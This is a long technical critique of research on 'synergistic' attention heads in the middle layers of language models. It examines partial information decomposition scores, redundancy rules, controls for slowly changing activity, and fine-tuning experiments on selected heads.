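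Llama and Gemma produced smooth curves in the first study and irregular ones in the second. This could be because the studies used different prompts and different sizes of Gemma, or because the scores compare heads by rank in the first study and by value in the second. Some of the irregularity may also be noise, since Galeano Muñoz and colleagues proved that persistent synergy is the hardest of the sixteen atoms to estimate. Running both versions of the score on the same recordings would narrow the possibilities, but nobody has done this.

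### "Interior" or "middle"

Zhang and colleagues test whether the most synergistic region of a model lies away from the outermost layers, and they state that it need not be at the exact centre. All five models meet this criterion, though it is a lenient one.

The claim that a model's peak lies in the interior is much weaker than the claim that it lies in the middle. If the peak fell at random on one of a model's 36 layers, it would miss the first two and last two layers 89% of the time, and the peaks of five such models would all miss them 55% of the time. A random peak would land in the middle third one time in three, and all five would do so about 0.4% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real models from related families are not independent draws and Zhang and colleagues never state how many layers count as outermost.

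Zhang and colleagues' explanations for the off-centre profiles are not convincing. They suggest that Qwen3-4B begins transforming information earlier because it has fewer layers. But Qwen's developers list 36 layers for both the 4B and the 8B model, and the 8B model has its peak in the middle. For Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, they argue that an early layer number may correspond to a more central position in a smaller model. But layer 12 is 33% of the way through a 36-layer model and 30% of the way through a 40-layer one, so adjusting for relative depth moves the region slightly further from the centre.

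The five head profiles therefore support the claim that interior layers are more synergistic than those at either end. Support for a peak in the middle is clear for Qwen3-8B but weak or absent for the others, so that stronger claim depends on the curves of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. In both studies, the layers nearest the input and those nearest the output lean towards redundancy. This pattern is more informative than the position of the peak, and a score that simply rose or fell with depth would not produce it.

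### Whole layers, and the neurons inside them

The layer-level profiles are the only published ones that cover ordinary MLP blocks. At each token, Zhang and colleagues recorded the length of the vector that each layer's MLP adds to the residual stream. They then compared all pairs of layers (630 in a 36-layer model).

In Qwen3-8B, redundancy is more prominent in the earlier layers and synergy grows gradually towards the later intermediate ones, so the profile is not an inverted U. Including attention reveals a distinct interior region, although it peaks somewhat later than the map of heads does. It also sharpens the profile in the other four models, but leaves the Llama and Gemma curves uneven. Zhang and colleagues accept that the exact profile depends on which part of the layer they measure.

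They argue that attention and the MLP produce the interior region together, with attention selecting information that the MLP then transforms. The measurements do not establish this, because there is no layer-level profile for attention alone. If attention alone produced an equally sharp peak, cooperation with the MLP would not be needed to explain it.

The combined series also depends on the angle between the attention and MLP vectors, because it is the length of their sum. If attention adds (3, 0) and the MLP adds (0, 4), the combined length is 5. If the MLP adds (−3, 0) instead, the two cancel and the combined length is 0, although both were active. Some of the sharper pattern could come from changes in this angle from token to token.

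Neither study decomposes individual MLP neurons. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues left out MLP blocks, and Zhang and colleagues reduce each block to one number per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each block has 14,336 neurons. The whole model has about 459,000, which form roughly 105 billion pairs, about 200,000 times the number of attention-head pairs. A full pairwise analysis is infeasible with the present method, though researchers could sample neurons. Riedl and Rosas list neurons among the possible units of analysis and mention sampling as a way to handle large networks, but they describe no such study of a language model.

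The nearest work concerns other kinds of network. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022), by Proca, Rosas and colleagues, decomposes information between individual neurons in networks that solve several tasks. Such a network can give each task its own neurons, or it can use the same neurons for several tasks and distinguish the tasks by the neurons' joint activity. The analysis takes the neurons of one layer as the sources and the whole next layer as the target. This is closer to the usual idea of information moving through a network than a comparison of one token with the next. Because the sources and target differ in this way, the results could not fill the gap in the layer profile even if the networks were of the same kind.

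### Other measurements at the same depth

A high score for persistent synergy does not show what the middle layers compute. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether these layers also handle more abstract information, using several measurements that do not rely on information decomposition.

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between what a layer adds to the residual stream and what is already there. It is positive when the layer reinforces existing directions, near zero when it adds a new one, and negative when it partly cancels existing ones. In the Qwen models, early and late layers mostly reinforce existing directions, while interior layers add weaker or opposing components. Llama has a strongly negative stretch in the middle, and Gemma's values fluctuate with depth. Except in Gemma, this measure divides the layers into a beginning, interior and end without using a synergy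 score.

#### Intrinsic dimension

A layer's vectors may have thousands of entries and still vary in only a few independent ways. Intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many. Zhang and colleagues collected vectors from the first 30 tokens, at most, of answers to 50 GSM8K questions. For each vector they measured the distances r₁, r₂, … r₂₀ to its 20 nearest neighbours and computed

intrinsic dimension = 1 / (average of log(r₂₀ / rⱼ)), for j from 1 to 19 and over all vectors

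If the vectors lie evenly along a line, the distance to the jth neighbour grows in proportion to j. On a flat surface it grows with the square root of j, which halves every logarithm and so doubles the estimated dimension. In Qwen3-8B the estimated dimension falls in the middle layers. The researchers take this to mean that the model has compressed the details of particular words, and they report broadly similar dips in the other four models.

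Earlier work found the opposite. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) examined five models with 32 layers each, including Llama 3 8B. In four of them, intrinsic dimension has a peak that starts around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. When the words of the text are in random order, the dimension stays low in all layers, so the peak seems to depend on meaningful language. The peak also occurs roughly where the layers begin to do reasonably well on tests of grammar and meaning.

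One group associates abstraction with low dimension and the other with high dimension. The two results need not conflict, because the samples and estimators differ. Cheng and colleagues took one vector from each of many thousands of unrelated 20-token passages. In the GSM8K sample, up to 30 vectors come from the same answer, so a vector's nearest neighbours may often be other tokens of that answer. Still, if a rise and a fall in dimension can both count as signs of abstraction, the fall alone is weak support for a synergistic core.

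Middle layers can also be compact for reasons that don't involve abstraction. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced one form of compression to the first token of the text, whose vector grows in some layers to thousands of times its usual length. When one vector is that long, the whole set of token vectors lies almost entirely along a single direction. In Llama 3 8B, their entropy-based measure of this spread fell to 0.02 bits, but it stayed at about 0.5 bits when they removed the first-layer MLP's contribution to that token. The GSM8K sample of Zhang and colleagues contains only vectors from the position where the model is generating, so the long first-token vector cannot have caused their dip directly.

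#### Rules and words

The remaining tests use short sequences of words that follow a pattern. In the pattern ABBA, for example, the first and last words match, and so do the middle two. Zhang and colleagues built the same patterns from two vocabularies with no words in common, so any similarity between the two versions should come from the pattern.

They first compared the versions with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each vocabulary, CKA measures how similar the sequences' vectors are to one another in a given layer, then scores how well the two sets of similarities agree. Agreement rises in the interior layers. However, the test includes both three-word patterns such as ABA and four-word patterns such as ABAB, so a layer that encoded only sequence length would still produce some agreement.

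A second test avoids that flaw by using six patterns of four words each. The model reads two complete examples of a pattern and then the first three words of another. The researchers trained a linear classifier, or probe, to identify the pattern from what a single layer adds to the residual stream. They trained it on one vocabulary and tested it on the other, then swapped the two. Accuracy is higher in the interior layers.

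A probe choosing among the six patterns (AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB) could reach 50% accuracy without using the complete examples, compared with one in six for random guessing. Each pattern begins with AAB, ABA or ABB, and each of these beginnings fits two patterns, so a layer that encoded only how the last three words repeat would let the probe narrow the choice to two. Only accuracy above 50% shows that the layer also carries the rule from those examples.

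As a control, the researchers trained another probe to identify the last visible word. This probe does comparatively badly in the same interior layers, so these layers seem to add more information about patterns and less about particular words. The word's identity can still remain in the stream from earlier layers, since both probes read only what a layer adds.

The curves differ in detail across the five models, with a broader interior region in Qwen3-14B and a more variable one in Gemma. The probe results are the best evidence in either study that the interior layers do something more abstract than the outer ones. They support the synergy score only indirectly, because they show that high synergy and more abstract processing occur at similar depths. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether heads with high persistent synergy carry more information about the rule than other heads in the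 same layer.

### Stages of processing

Both groups connect their profiles with the older idea that a language model processes text in stages. On this view, early layers assemble tokens into words, middle layers do more general work, and late layers turn the result into a choice of token.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, gave the idea its best-known form after studying GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They proposed four stages:

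1. Detokenisation combines nearby tokens that belong to the same word or name. Attention in the early layers falls more heavily on the previous five tokens than attention later on.
2. Feature engineering builds up information about meaning and context. If one converts the residual stream into a prediction at this depth, the prediction has hardly begun to resemble the final one.
3. Prediction ensembling begins about halfway through. Many components each raise or lower the probability of particular tokens, somewhat like voters.
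4. Residual sharpening, at the very end, removes features that would blur the final prediction.

Lad and colleagues called the boundaries fuzzy and the evidence tentative, and later work has made parts of the account more precise. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that detokenisation takes place mainly in the first 6% to 30% of layers across twelve models. How far it extends depends on how the model represents token positions, not on its size. The process starts in the first layer, where a few attention heads pass a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of a word, and the MLP combines that signal with the piece itself.

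Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three stages with approximate boundaries. The first 20% of layers mix information between tokens, the next 65% compress it, and the last 15% refine the prediction. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adopts these stages but notes that mixing can also be high in the middle layers of Llama-style models. If the middle covers 65% of a model, most of the interior regions that Zhang and colleagues found would count as middle, but "middle" would then be almost as broad a term as "interior".

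The stages fit the outline of the layer profile, in which both ends behave differently from the middle, but they explain less well why the ends should be redundant. Assembling a word from its pieces is a natural example of synergy, because often no single piece identifies the word. Early layers can do this and still have low scores that label them "redundant", because persistent synergy leaves out information that a pair of units combines and then passes to one unit.

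The second half of the model raises a similar difficulty. Components that promote the same token seem redundant, but Lad and colleagues place the start of this behavior near the midpoint, where the inverted U of synergy peaks.

The three-stage account is even harder to reconcile with a core that integrates information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that many attention heads in the middle layers put most of their weight on the first token, which contributes almost nothing to their output. Because attention heads are the components that mix information between tokens, mixing largely stops in these layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless describe these layers as the main site of complex integration, based on scores computed from how the output of the same heads rises and falls.

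## What else could produce the pattern

An inverted U is evidence of joint processing in the middle layers only if nothing simpler produces the same curve. The ranking, the redundancy rule, the short recordings and the use of one number per token can each affect the curve's shape.

### What the ranking guarantees

The rank differences used by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues always add up to zero, so even an untrained model has components at the "synergistic" end of the ranking. Only the location of those components in the model is informative.

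How strongly the high-scoring heads cluster in the middle layers is hard to tell, because the published curves are all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the two rankings of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B were random, a head's two ranks would typically differ by about 400 places, and the average difference for a layer of 32 heads would typically be about 74 places above or below zero. The rescaled curve would be jagged, but it would still run from 0 to 1, because one layer would have the lowest average and another the highest. At the other extreme, if one layer held the 32 most synergistic heads and they were also the 32 least redundant, its average would be 992. The unscaled averages would show where real layers fall between these values. Without them, the evidence against chance is that the curves are smooth and agree across models.

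Because of the subtraction, the curve also doesn't show which ranking produces its shape. It would be an inverted U if middle-layer heads had more persistent synergy than the others, or if they had the same amount of synergy and less redundancy.

### Two series that never interact

The following calculation finds the persistent synergy score that two heads receive if neither influences the other. It is new, but it uses only the published formula, with minimum mutual information (MMI) as the redundancy rule and Gaussian variables.

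Suppose there are two heads, and each one's activity at the next token is 0.8 times its present activity plus new random noise. Each head's activity then has a correlation of 0.8 between one token and the next. If the noise in the two heads is correlated, perhaps because both read the same residual stream, their activities at the same token have a correlation r.

Let a be the information that a head's present activity carries about its own next activity, and b the information it carries about the other head's next activity:

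a = −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) = 0.737 bits

b = −½ log₂(1 − (0.8r)²)

Someone who knows the first head's present activity learns nothing more about its next activity from the second head, so I(12; 1′) is just a. The same is true of I(12; 2′), I(1; 12′) and I(2; 12′). For any r below 1, the time-delayed mutual information I(12; 12′) is 2a. The terms of the formula are then

h(12) = 2a − a = a

h(1) = h(2) = a − a = 0

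h(R) = a − b − b + b = a − b

and they give

Syn→Syn = a + (a − b) = 2a − b

Red→Red = b

| Correlation r between the two heads | Persistent synergy (bits) | Persistent redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 1 (identical series) | 0 | 0.74 |

In the first row the heads are independent, yet the formula counts all the information in the system as persistent synergy. The same formula gives 0.13 bits, about an eleventh as much, for Mediano and colleagues' linear system with independent noise, in which the two units do influence each other.

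The odd-looking results in the last two rows come from the small difference between two almost identical series. This difference is itself a series with a lag-one correlation of 0.8, and it can be seen only by observing both heads. Mutual information does not depend on scale, so the tiny difference counts for as much as a large one until it disappears at r = 1.

For independent heads, the formula assigns 0.737 bits each to Un¹→Un¹ and Un²→Un². These two atoms are expected and already account for all the information. The formula also adds 1.47 bits of persistent synergy and 0.737 bits each of Red→Syn and Syn→Red, then cancels these with four atoms of −0.737 bits each. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues warn that MMI can produce negative atoms at two moments, and it does so even for two independent series.

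For two independent heads, persistent synergy is twice the information that the less predictable head's past activity gives about its own future activity. A pair gets 0.42 bits if both lag-one correlations are 0.5, and 2.40 bits if both are 0.9. In a model whose heads were all independent, ranking them by average persistent synergy would therefore rank them by how slowly their activity changes. If the slowest heads were in the middle layers, those layers would show the most synergy even though no heads interacted.

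Correlation between heads has the opposite effect. If a is held fixed, raising the correlation r increases persistent redundancy and reduces persistent synergy by the same amount. Outer layers would therefore look redundant if their heads simply rose and fell together with many other heads in the model.

The calculation shows that a high score is not enough to establish joint processing, and that a study needs controls for slow activity. It does not show that the profile in real language models is an artefact. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report how self-predictable the heads in each layer are, and self-predictability might not follow an inverted U across the layers.

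A better estimator would not remove the problem, because even a perfect one would report strong synergy for some uncoupled series. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues test their neural estimator, DIPHINE, on simulated systems that include one such pair. The two series have lag-one correlations of 0.7 and 0.8, and their noise has a correlation of 0.3. The formula gives this pair about 0.93 bits of persistent synergy and 0.03 bits of persistent redundancy.

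The same question applies to their analysis of real data. In recordings of heartbeat and breathing, the largest atoms were persistent synergy, which they describe as synergistic integration, and the information that each signal stored on its own. Heartbeat and breathing do affect each other, but two slow signals that did not affect each other would also score high on these atoms.

### Can independent sources share information?

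The result for independent heads is a version of the two-bit copy, so the objection to Williams and Beer's rule in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* applies here too. The objection, as *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) summarizes it, is that the rule confuses "sameness of amount" with "sameness of information".

Critics turned the objection into a requirement called the identity property. When the target is a copy of both sources, redundancy must equal the mutual information between the sources. A weaker version, independent identity, applies only to independent sources, for which redundancy must be zero. A rule that finds no redundancy in the example with r = 0 assigns all 1.47 bits to the two heads' unique storage and none to persistent synergy. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the pair has no synergy or only synergy.

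Defenders of MMI can reply that zero is not obviously right either, because theorists disagree about the two-bit copy. *On extractable shared information* (2017) cites an example from game theory in which independent variables intuitively share some information, but it also reports the view that a full bit is too much for the two-bit copy.

Other rules also have odd properties. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* mentions one that assigns −0.585 bits of redundancy to an exclusive-or, although neither source alone carries any information about the target. The paper also proves that no rule can meet two reasonable requirements without violating a more basic one. The two requirements are that information about a target can be added up in steps and that relabelling outcomes changes nothing. A rule that meets both must either count some information as shared when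 one source has none, or count less than all of it as shared when each of two sources fully determines the target.

So there is no correct rule that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues overlooked. But MMI is a particularly risky choice for recordings of slowly changing activity, because those are the cases where it gives synergy between unrelated series.

### Drift and short recordings

A head's activity may also drift over the course of a reply, partly because the text gets longer. A head that spreads its attention evenly then averages more vectors, and the average of vectors pointing in different directions tends to get shorter as their number grows.

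Drift shared by many heads affects the score differently from slow, independent changes in each head. If a common trend accounts for half the variance of each of two series and the rest is unrelated noise, the formula gives 0.21 bits of persistent redundancy and only 0.05 of persistent synergy. A model would have the reported profile if its outer-layer heads followed a common trend while its middle-layer heads drifted slowly and independently. Drift also violates the method's assumption that a series has the same statistics throughout, which is necessary for one long series to stand in for many repetitions. A reply that first answers a question and then adds explanation may not meet this condition.

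Correlations between slowly changing series are also harder to estimate. If two unrelated series each have a lag-one correlation of 0.8, 99 steps give only about as much information about the correlation between them as 22 independent observations. Chance correlations will be common, especially among the heads that change most slowly.

Such errors affect persistent synergy most, because it combines several of them. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues counted 96 possible orderings of the quantities that MMI compares, and persistent synergy contains six errors in 32 of these orderings and four in the other 64. In their simulations, DIPHINE improved most when they increased the recording from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. Even 1,000 steps is ten times the length of a reply recorded by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. A Gaussian estimator would need less data than a neural network.

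Some of the error is systematic. Riedl and Rosas point out that simple estimates of mutual information are too high on average, which inflates synergy. For unrelated Gaussian variables, 99 independent steps give an average error of about 0.03 bits for I(12; 12′) and 0.007 bits for each pair of single variables. An equal error for every pair would not change their ranking, but the error could differ between layers if some layers' heads change more slowly than others.

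### More information, more synergy

Even with the right rule and unlimited data, comparing synergy between layers would be difficult, because the balance between synergy and redundancy depends on the total amount of information. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, illustrate this with a target that is half of one source plus half of another plus noise. They change only the amount of noise. With their settings, MMI gives 1.12 bits of synergy and 0.88 of redundancy when noise is lowest. When the noise variance is 100 times as high, it gives 0.03 bits of synergy and 0.07 of redundancy, so the system changes from mainly synergistic to mainly redundant even though the sources combine in the same way.

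Dividing each part by the total does not correct the problem. In this example, synergy still falls from 56% of the total to 26%. The parts do not scale linearly with the total. In random Gaussian systems, most of the information is unique or redundant when the total is small, and most of it is synergy when the total is large. In the extreme case, two sources together determine the target exactly and the total is infinite, but each source alone provides a finite amount of information, and the rest is synergy. Liardi and colleagues found similar behaviour under other redundancy rules.

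Their alternative is to compare each system with a null model. The researcher measures the total information in the real system and generates many random systems with the same total. The normalised score is the share of these random systems that have less synergy than the real one, so a score of 0.9 would mean that the real system has more synergy than 90% of them.

Fernando Rosas and Pedro Mediano co-wrote the paper and also worked on the language-model study, which has no such normalisation. Its ranking removes differences in scale between models, but not differences in total information between heads within a model. If middle-layer heads were more predictable from one token to the next, they could rank higher for that reason alone.

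However, this kind of null model would not solve the problem of independent series, because it corrects for the amount of information but not for the redundancy rule. With r = 0, persistent synergy under MMI equals the entire total, so the pair would probably also score high against random systems with the same total.

### One number for a whole vector

The L2 norm ignores a vector's direction. If a head output a different vector at every token, but always with the same length, its activity series would be constant and would contain no measurable information, however much the head contributed to the model's answer.

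This loss can make the scores too low, because the length of a vector can never carry more information about the future than the vector itself. It can also turn redundancy into synergy. Suppose two heads both carry the same two random bits, A and B, so their information about A is entirely redundant. If the number recorded for the first head depends only on whether A and B match, and the number for the second depends only on B, neither number alone reveals anything about A. The two together determine A, so the recorded information about A is entirely synergistic.

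In the middle layers, where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found many heads nearly idle, the length may mainly reflect whether a head is doing anything. The activity of such a head would be low at most tokens and higher at a few, which is far from a bell curve. Riedl and Rosas warn that Gaussian methods may misestimate the decomposition in such cases. They suggest either an estimator without the Gaussian assumption or a transformation that gives each variable a bell-shaped distribution while preserving the order of its values. Even after this transformation, two variables may not jointly follow a bell curve.

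### Groups larger than two

The restriction to pairs of heads could matter, because Liardi, Rosas and colleagues argued in *Statistical Dark Matter* (October 2026) that relationships among three or more parts are the normal case in large systems.

O-information summarizes a group of variables in a single number, which is negative when synergy outweighs redundancy. By this measure, synergy dominates about 63% of all possible correlation patterns among three Gaussian variables. With eight variables, it took more than 1,000 random draws to find a system dominated by redundancy. When fitted to synthetic data with relationships among three or more variables, models that allow only pairwise relationships matched the averages and covariances to within about 1%. But they underestimated synergy, and the gap widened as the number of variables grew.

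Pairwise Gaussian scores probably miss much of the synergy among a thousand heads, and they may miss a different share in each layer, which could affect where the synergistic core appears. If most large random systems are synergistic, then only the arrangement of synergy in a trained network could be a sign of intelligence, not its presence. Liardi and colleagues studied random distributions, and they say it is still unknown whether real complex systems are as synergistic.

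### How the method's defenders can reply

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues concede the criticism of the L2 norm and suggest measures that account for the geometry of the vectors. They present the scores as a way to find large-scale patterns, a more modest aim than measuring the synergy of any particular pair.

Their best evidence against an artefact is that the inverted U is absent early in the training of Pythia-1B, so neither the ranking nor the layout of the network is enough to create it. This rules out any artefact that would appear in every transformer. Slow activity could still explain the pattern, because training changes both the text a model writes and how its heads respond to that text. Heads in the middle layers could learn to respond more steadily over a sentence, which would show up as synergy in the score.

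Defenders can also cite studies whose results held under more than one redundancy rule. Mediano and colleagues based their main results on common change in surprisal, a rule that counts information as shared only at moments when all the relevant terms have the same sign. They got the same findings when they repeated the analyses with MMI, including for a simulation of activity in 83 brain regions. Liardi and colleagues report consistent results from human brain recordings under several rules once they applied their null models.

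These checks make it less likely that everything depends on MMI, but they tested claims other than the layer profile. In the brain simulation, Mediano and colleagues tracked a measure of integration that sums many atoms, and averaged it over all pairs of regions. They did not rank regions by persistent synergy and persistent redundancy, the step that produces that profile.

The second rule must also be able to give a different answer. Riedl and Rosas describe a study of groups of AI agents that used both MMI and Williams and Beer's rule. Both rules assign a full bit of redundancy to two unrelated bits, so their agreement does little to rule out the problem of independent sources. The study did compare its results with a null model that accounts for autocorrelation, which is the control most relevant to attention heads. Riedl and Rosas say that pairwise ranks of the kind used for the synergistic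 core need a null model, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report none.

### Controls that would decide

The first control breaks the relationship between two heads while leaving each head's time series intact. Researchers can shift one series by, say, 30 tokens relative to the other and move the values that fall off the end to the start. They can also pair one head's activity on one prompt with the other head's activity on a different prompt, which also keeps any drift common to all replies. Shuffling individual tokens would not work, because it destroys the slow changes the control is supposed to preserve. Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffling whole blocks of a time series instead.

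With MMI, a pair can gain "synergy" when shifting one series destroys the pair's real relationship. Shifting raises persistent synergy from 0.95 to 1.47 bits in the example with r = 0.9, and from 0.13 to 0.61 in Mediano and colleagues' system with interacting units. Testing whether real pairs score higher than shifted ones could therefore mislead. A more useful test is to recompute the entire layer profile from shifted series, ranking synergy and redundancy separately. If the synergy ranking still peaks in the middle layers, slow activity is enough to explain that peak. If the peak disappears, it depends on relationships between heads.

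A second control is to repeat the analysis with a rule that does not treat unrelated sources as redundant. Researchers could use common change in surprisal, which Mediano and colleagues have already extended to two moments, but they should first check its result for independent series. Changing the time step would be an even simpler test. In the worked example, a time step of five tokens lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.33 and the persistent synergy between independent heads from 1.47 bits to 0.16. Researchers could check whether the real scores decline in the same way.

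The last control is to keep more of each head's output, for example several numbers that summarise its direction as well as its length. DIPHINE can handle parts with up to ten dimensions each, but Galeano Muñoz and colleagues trained it on 100,000 steps to do so. The 60 replies in the study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues contain 5,940 steps in total, so researchers would need much longer recordings. They would also have to sample from the half million pairs in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, because the estimator trains a separate network for each pair.

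## Evidence from training: checkpoints and selective fine-tuning

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used training to gather evidence that recordings from finished models cannot provide. They followed the layer profile as it formed, and they also restricted further training to chosen heads and measured how much the model improved.

### The profile forms during training

In the earliest checkpoints, or saved copies, of Pythia-1B, the scores look random, and the inverted U emerges gradually over training. Every checkpoint has the same architecture of 16 layers with eight attention heads each, so the architecture alone does not produce the curve.

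This is good evidence against a purely architectural origin. Architecture could still play a part, because a stack of layers that all write to one residual stream might develop a distinct middle under almost any training.

The text the model writes also changes during training. If each checkpoint wrote its own replies, as in the main analysis, the heads were processing nearly random tokens at first and proper sentences later. Feeding the same passage to every checkpoint would separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the text, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not mention doing this.

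They also suggest that the core may be a marker of "learned competence or intelligence". The Pythia result cannot establish this, because they plot no test scores alongside the profile. Within a single model, many other things also change steadily during training, such as the size of the weights, how narrowly heads focus their attention and how slowly their activity varies, so a gradual rise in the profile would match any of them. The curves are also rescaled, which hides whether the hump keeps growing as the model improves.

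A better test would compare models that were trained for the same amount of time but differ in ability. Researchers could use Pythia models of several sizes, or train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with its words shuffled. If the model trained on shuffled text also developed a synergistic core, the core would not be a sign of competence in language.

Earlier experiments on small networks suggest that competence is only one influence on the balance between synergy and redundancy. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* reports that synergy increases as a network learns several different tasks. It also reports that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, increases redundancy in the hidden layers of networks learning a single logic gate. The training method can therefore change this balance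 even when the task stays the same.

### Training half of the heads

For the second experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They ranked its attention heads and updated only the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. They then tested the model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

They repeated this comparison under two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. For the reinforcement learning, they used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. As *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, this removes the need for a second network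 to estimate how good an answer is likely to be.

In GRPO, an answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. A clipping rule limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, the group provides no useful signal.

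| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | OpenMathInstruct-2, about 14 million problem-solution pairs, many of which share a problem | MATH training problems |
| Amount of training | Not stated | 5,000 steps with 8 sampled answers each |
| Runs per condition | 5 | 5 |
| Score used for each run | Final checkpoint, which was also the best | Best of six checkpoints |
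| Synergistic half against random half | No significant difference | Synergistic half better, Hedges' g about 1.4 |
| Synergistic half against redundant half | No significant difference | Synergistic half better, Hedges' g about 5.0 |
| Random half against redundant half | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not explain whether training changed the weights that synergistic and redundant heads share. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has 28 layers with 12 heads each, so each half, synergistic or redundant, has 168 heads. Groups of six heads share the weights that produce the vectors they read from earlier tokens, and one group can include heads from both halves.

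### The size of the effect

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread between runs. It is the difference divided by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, multiplied by a small-sample correction of about 0.90 for two groups of five. A g of 5.0 is very large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

A large effect size does not mean that the gain in accuracy was large. A g of 5.0 means a difference of about 2.8 percentage points if the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points, and about 17 if it was 3 points. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues show the accuracies in a bar chart but do not state them in the text. They also leave the starting model and a model with all its heads updated out of the comparison, so we cannot tell from the effect sizes whether training the redundant half helped at all.

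The advantage over a random half is much less certain. With five runs per group, a g of 1.4 gives a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard correction for the experiment's six comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.008. The advantage over the redundant half would easily meet that threshold, but the advantage over the random half would not.

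In the three reinforcement-learning comparisons, accuracy must also have varied much more between runs in the random condition than in the other two. If the spread had been the same in all three, the random half would have been about four standard deviations better than the redundant half, which would be highly significant. The difference was not significant, so the spread in the random condition was probably more than twice as large as in the others. This may be because each run used a different random half and some halves were much better to train than others. Reporting which heads were in the better halves would help show whether synergy was the property that mattered.

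Choosing the best of six checkpoints inflates the scores, because the highest of six independent measurements is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the true value. All three conditions used the same rule, so the inflation would favour one condition only if that condition's scores fluctuated more between checkpoints. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of problems would have avoided this.

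Noise in the test is probably a smaller concern. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that scores can change considerably with the random seed used in evaluation, but the problem was worst for benchmarks with only 30 or 40 questions. MATH has thousands of questions, and even its common short version, MATH-500, has 500.

### Memorising and generalising

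Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast between the two kinds of training by associating supervised fine-tuning with memorisation and reinforcement learning with generalisation. They argue that a model can store memorised facts anywhere, so it makes no difference which heads supervised fine-tuning updates, but that generalisation depends on the synergistic core.

They take the distinction from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a vision-language model under one set of rules and tested it under another. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the text version of the game, reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised training lowered it to 3.4%. The gap was far wider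 in a navigation task that switched from compass directions to left and right, where reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8% and supervised training lowered it to 1.3%.

The experiment on synergistic heads has no such change of rules. After either kind of training, the model was tested on new problems of a familiar type. Supervised training can help with these too. For example, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on OpenMathInstruct-2 scored 15.9 points higher on MATH than Meta's instruction-tuned version. The labels "memorisation" and "generalisation", which come from another study, therefore do not describe anything measured in the experiment on synergistic heads.

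The distinction also does not hold everywhere. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated many mathematical models under the same conditions and found that supervised fine-tuning generalised more consistently than reinforcement learning. However, several of their supervised models were trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, which gave supervised training an advantage in the comparison. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also notes that supervised training on a stronger model's output can match or beat reinforcement learning. It looks to the training data to explain reinforcement learning's usual advantage, and the training data also differed between the two halves of the synergy experiment.

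Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning changes far fewer weights than supervised training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of parameters unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised training. If reinforcement learning relies on small changes to particular weights, it could matter a lot whether those weights are in the half that the model can update. Supervised training, which changes nearly all the weights, might reach the same accuracy through either half. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the results without assuming memorisation.

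The supervised experiment could also have missed a real difference between the synergistic and redundant halves. With five runs per group, it would miss a true difference of 1.5 standard deviations nearly half the time. It would almost never miss one as large as 5.0, so the two kinds of training probably do differ in how the synergistic half compares with the redundant half. But if supervised training barely changed the model's accuracy, all three conditions would tie regardless of the role of synergy. The accuracies before and after training would show whether this happened.

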